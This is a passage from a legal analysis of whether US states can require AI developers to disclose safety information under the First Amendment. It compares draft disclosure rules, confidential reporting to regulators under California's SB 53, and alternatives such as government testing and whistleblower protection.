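Different wording would help more. Srinivasan noted that the manufacturers presumably would not have objected to describing their products in the words of the statutory definition. Some companies, including Canon, were already doing essentially that. For AI, a state could replace the label with a sentence such as "No independent evaluator has tested this model for its ability to help make biological weapons." That statement is longer and less alarming, and anyone with the records can check whether it is true.

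US law already requires some statements of this kind. Makers of dietary supplements that claim certain health effects must add that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim. If the government has not rated a new car in its crash tests, the manufacturer must say so on the window sticker. Neither statement says that the product is dangerous.

A general warning that "this model may contribute to a catastrophe" would be harder to defend, because it would face the same scientific dispute as the cancer warnings. Randolph asked whether a label linking engines to global warming would state a fact or an opinion, and observed that deleting the words "in my opinion" can often make an opinion look like a fact. Calvert objects to social media warnings on the practical ground that states spend taxpayers' money on long lawsuits to defend them, and that objection would apply here too.

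### One safety concern, written four ways

Suppose a legislature is worried that a new model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. It wants developers to publish something about this on their websites when they release a model. Here are four possible drafts:

1. **Label:** "The developer shall describe the model as 'not found to be catastrophe-safe' unless an independent evaluator has certified it."
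2. **Risk judgment:** "The developer shall state how likely the model is to contribute to a biological attack, and whether that risk is acceptable."
3. **Summary of an existing assessment:** "If the developer has assessed whether the model could help a person make a biological weapon, it shall summarize the assessment and its result in its own words."
4. **Test facts:** "The developer shall state whether it tested the model's ability to help a person make a biological weapon. For each test, it shall give the name, version, date, setup and score."

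The table predicts how each would fare under the reasoning of the 2015 majority, the 2015 dissent and the 2026 climate-disclosure majority.

| Draft | 2015 majority | 2015 dissent | 2026 climate-disclosure majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Fails | Probably fails, because "safe" sounds like an opinion | Probably fails |
| Risk judgment | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Summary of an existing assessment | Uncertain, and the state needs strong evidence | Probably survives | Uncertain |
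| Test facts | Uncertain, and the state needs strong evidence | Survives | Probably survives |

The least certain prediction about the first two drafts is how Srinivasan, the dissenting judge, would treat the label. He might see the phrase as another term of art if it appeared in quotation marks beside its definition in a long technical report. He would be less likely to accept it by itself on a product page.

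The risk judgment improves on the label by letting the developer choose its own words, one of the milder alternatives the manufacturers proposed in 2015. But the developer still has to give an opinion on a contested subject. Srinivasan would not apply *Zauderer* to "subjective opinion", and the climate majority would find that the requirement has both features it disliked in SB 261, a prediction and a value judgment. The state would also gain very little from taking this legal risk, since a developer could comply by writing "very unlikely, and yes".

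The third draft is the closest to SB 53, and how a court would rule on it is the hardest to predict. It concerns the developer's own product and an assessment already completed, which should help under the climate majority's reasoning. But the result may itself be a forecast, and the fact that the company has already written it down may not help under *X Corp.* The legislature could reduce the legal risk by limiting the summary to the model's abilities and the performance of its safeguards.

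The word "if" in that draft also lets a developer avoid the duty by not making an assessment. SB 53 partly closes this loophole by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers risk assessment. That requirement makes the disclosure more useful but weakens the argument that the state is only asking for something the company already has.

A requirement to publish test scores has the best chance of being upheld under all three approaches. The 2015 majority would not apply *Zauderer* to scores published on a website, so the state would need evidence that publishing them does some good and that milder methods would not work as well. Srinivasan would probably see the scores as ordinary product information, like a country of origin. The climate majority would probably treat them like a company's figures for its own emissions and apply intermediate scrutiny, so the state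 would need evidence there too.

The fourth draft leaves out how the developer interprets its scores. But a developer that has to publish a worrying score has a strong reason to explain it voluntarily. SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so California could act against an explanation that the developer knew was false.

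## Does reporting to a regulator in confidence avoid the problem?

If a state cannot require a developer to publish a forecast of catastrophe, it might still be able to require the developer to give it to an official in confidence. SB 53 already takes this approach to the risks of models used internally.

A private report burdens speech less than a public one because the company does not have to give its own customers a message it dislikes. But the company still has to write something it might prefer not to say, for a regulator that may have the power to investigate it. Courts disagree about how closely to review such requirements.

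### A hedge fund and its regulator

The leading case supporting lenient review is the D.C. Circuit's *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011). Investment managers who control at least $100 million in securities must report their holdings to the SEC every quarter, and the SEC normally publishes them. Full Value, a hedge fund, bought shares in companies to influence their management. It feared that publication would drive up the price of shares it still wanted to buy.

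A manager could ask the SEC to keep a list confidential, but the manager had to describe its investment strategy and explain why publication would do harm. Full Value refused to supply this information and argued that even telling the SEC was compelled speech. Judge Brown disagreed because the SEC was the fund's "only audience". She compared the requirement to filing a tax return and asked only whether it was a rational way to decide which lists should stay confidential. The court did not rule on publication because the SEC might still agree to confidentiality, and the fund could sue before anything became public.

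The decision helps a state that wants developers to report more than bare facts. A manager's explanation of why publication would cause harm is a prediction, but Brown did not apply a stricter test to it. A developer could respond that Brown also relied on the special treatment courts give securities regulation, which AI laws may not receive. The conflict-minerals ruling doesn't help the developer much against confidential reporting, because it concerned public SEC filings.

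### California's donor lists

Ten years later, the Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) showed that a promise of secrecy may not be enough. California made charities give its attorney general a tax form naming their major donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. The state said it needed the forms to investigate fraud and would keep them confidential. Two conservative charities objected that donors would fear harassment.

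The justices struck down the requirement by 6 to 3. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that assurances of confidentiality may reduce the burden of disclosure but "do not eliminate it". Despite its assurances, California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on its website, and an expert witness could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in a web address.

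The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", a test for laws that make people reveal their associations. Such a law must serve an important government interest and be narrowly tailored to it, but it need not be the least restrictive option. California failed the test because about 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, yet the trial judge had not found "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting the forms in advance had helped an investigation. Officials could instead have sent a subpoena or an audit letter to a charity they suspected.

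This case concerned freedom of association, and a report that someone stole a model's weights does not reveal anyone's political allegiances, so a court might not apply the same test to AI developers. A developer could still use the court's reasoning to challenge a confidential reporting duty. Incident reports should withstand that challenge better than donor lists did, because officials cannot subpoena a developer about an incident they have never heard of, and the duty covers only a few companies.

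The quarterly summaries of internal risk are more vulnerable to a legal challenge. If the Office of Emergency Services only files them, a developer could argue that California is again collecting sensitive information just in case. The state would have a stronger case if it could show that qualified staff read the summaries and acted on them.

Security also matters more than it did for the charities, because a report on how a model got around its controls could help an attacker. Under SB 53, only staff with a specific need to know can see reports on internal use, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

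### Two approaches in the Ninth Circuit

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit case about online risks to children, California argued that the companies' reports raised no free-speech problem because they were confidential. The court rejected the argument, citing the donor case. It accepted that keeping the reports confidential made the law somewhat narrower, but noted that this might also make them less effective at informing the public. A state that promises confidentiality therefore can't easily defend the same report as a way to inform consumers.

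A year later, a different Ninth Circuit panel was more sympathetic to reports made to government. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Oregon drug-price case, the drug makers wanted courts to presume that strict scrutiny applies to any compelled report unless it counts as commercial speech. Oregon wanted strict scrutiny only if a report to an agency had to contain a political or ideological statement.

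Judge Koh saw "several compelling reasons" for Oregon's approach. One was that two other appeals courts had used it, the D.C. Circuit in the hedge-fund case and the Eighth Circuit in a 1995 decision that let the Internal Revenue Service demand details of people who had made certain cash payments. Another was that it would spare judges from applying commercial-speech tests developed for very different facts. But the court upheld the Oregon law by classifying the reports as commercial speech, so a later panel may not consider itself bound by this discussion.

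The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the reports on children required opinions on which lawful content is harmful and so might have faced strict scrutiny under the approach in the Oregon case too. Drug prices and production costs are much less ideological. Judge Bea, who dissented in part in the Oregon case, would still have struck down the duty to explain price increases, but he would have let the state require figures such as prices and sales revenue.

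A confidential incident report about a model already on sale would probably count as commercial speech and survive intermediate scrutiny. The choice of approach matters most for a model that a company uses only internally, because a report about it may have no link to a transaction. Under the drug makers' approach, the state would then face strict scrutiny. It could argue that confidential reporting is the milder alternative to publication, but the developer might propose an even milder one, such as a subpoena when an employee raises a safety concern. Under Oregon's approach, the report would get lenient review unless a judge found it ideological.

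### Can the state ask in private for what it cannot make public?

Confidential reporting probably avoids the problem sometimes, depending on what was wrong with the public version. Confidentiality largely removes the objection that ordinary readers will misunderstand a true statement, because officials can ask the company what it meant. It also weakens Judge Randolph's objection that a company must "confess blood on its hands", since he was concerned with what the company had to tell consumers. A danger label in a confidential report would serve little purpose anyway, because officials can judge the danger from the evidence.

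California could not make reports on "hateful" or "biased" answers neutral by having developers send them confidentially to an official, because developers would still have to take a position on a contested political subject.

It is less clear whether the law can require a confidential forecast of catastrophe. In Washington, D.C., the hedge-fund case suggests that the government could. In California, a developer would compare the forecast to the climate-risk reports. The state would answer that those reports were public and that an engineer's risk estimate, submitted to an emergency office, is not ideology. The state's position seems stronger than it would be for a public forecast, but no court has decided the question.

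A state could reduce the First Amendment risk by asking for test logs and assessments that the developer already has. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit objected to the "forced creation" of subjective opinions about harms to children, and asking for existing documents avoids that part of the problem. But developers might respond by writing less down.

### If the agency later publishes the report

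Having an agency publish information can be a milder alternative to making a company speak. In *Riley*, the fundraising case on which xAI relied, the Supreme Court suggested that North Carolina could publish the financial forms that fundraisers filed with it. Donors could then read the figures without hearing them during a request for money. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit inferred that publishing a report made to government should not necessarily change how courts review the requirement to file it.

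This does not let a state collect whatever opinions it likes and post them. In *X Corp.*, social media companies would have sent their reports to California's attorney general, who would have put them online, and the court still applied strict scrutiny. A court is more likely to accept a law that requires developers to send test results to the state for publication.

Publication also raises a separate property claim. The D.C. Circuit explained that a trade secret keeps its value if the person who receives it must protect it. Oregon may publish drug makers' trade secrets when the public interest requires it. By December 2023, drug makers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to their trade association, PhRMA, and the state had published none of them. The Ninth Circuit rejected a general challenge to Oregon's power to publish, but PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review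 the decision, arguing that publication would destroy the secrets' value. An AI law could give developers notice before any publication, so that a judge can settle such disputes while the information is still secret.

SB 53's yearly, anonymized summary of incidents is a more limited form of publication. The Office of Emergency Services will write it in its own name, so no developer has to adopt its wording. But so few companies make frontier models that anonymity may be hard to preserve. If one of them suffered a serious theft of model weights, readers might be able to identify the company from almost any useful description.

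Companies can be more candid with a regulator when it keeps their information confidential. *Transparency and Confidentiality (2014)*, an article about financial regulation, argues that banks become reluctant to share information voluntarily if they cannot tell whether regulators will protect it. POGO (2010), a watchdog group, objected when Congress gave the SEC broad power to withhold records obtained from the firms it regulates, warning that the public needs access to such records to hold the SEC accountable. Congress repealed the provision that autumn.

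Confidential reporting could considerably weaken outside scrutiny of AI developers. When METR disputed the grounds for one of Anthropic's risk ratings, other people could compare the two arguments. If only officials had received the rating, the public would have had to trust them to spot the weakness and act on it.

### Other ways to get the information

A state can also seek safety information without making the developer publish its own assessment. Each method leaves the public unable to check something.

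| Method | Who makes the claims? | What can the public check? | What might stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | The developer, to officials | Very little | A mistake that officials miss |
| Government testing | The government | Any results and methods it publishes | What the developer found before release |
| Outside audit | The auditor | The published findings, but usually not the evidence | Problems outside the audit's scope |
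| Whistleblower protection | An employee who chooses to speak | Usually nothing unless officials act | Problems that nobody reports |
| Penalties for false statements | The developer, if it chooses to speak | Whatever the developer publishes | Whatever it leaves out |

**Government testing** largely avoids the compelled-speech problem because officials publish their conclusions in the government's name, even when they label a model dangerous. They may need only an ordinary account to test a released model. To test an unreleased one, they would need a law requiring the developer to give them access. That requirement looks more like a rule about conduct than speech, but it could raise disputes over security and property.

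The state also needs computers and experts. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could support safety testing, but the work depends on funding. Even a well-equipped laboratory could not reconstruct an incident inside a company by testing the finished model. If officials withhold dangerous details of a biology test, outsiders have to trust the government's summary instead of the developer's.

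An outside audit lets a specialist examine documents that the public should not see. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. If the auditor reports only to the state, the developer does not have to publish a judgment about itself. If the developer must post the findings, as in Illinois, it is again compelled to speak, though in the auditor's words. In either case, readers depend on the competence and independence of an auditor paid by the developer.

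Whistleblower protection relies on speech that an employee chooses to make. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the developer is breaking its disclosure rules under SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

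These protections do not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, or disclosures to journalists. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from the public records law, so an employee's warning may start an investigation without the public learning anything. The state receives no warning if employees stay silent out of loyalty or fear, or do not know about the problem.

The constitutional case for penalizing false statements is strong when a developer is promoting a product, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The case is weaker for an executive's essay about the future of AI, because the Supreme Court has protected some deliberate lies outside commerce. In 2012, for example, it struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals.

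If reporting is voluntary, these penalties also give a cautious developer a reason to say less and to avoid any overall claim about safety. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the pressure to stay silent but makes violations harder to prove. Confidential reports could help prove them, because officials could compare what a developer told them with what it told the public. But the public would probably learn of a contradiction only if the state sued.
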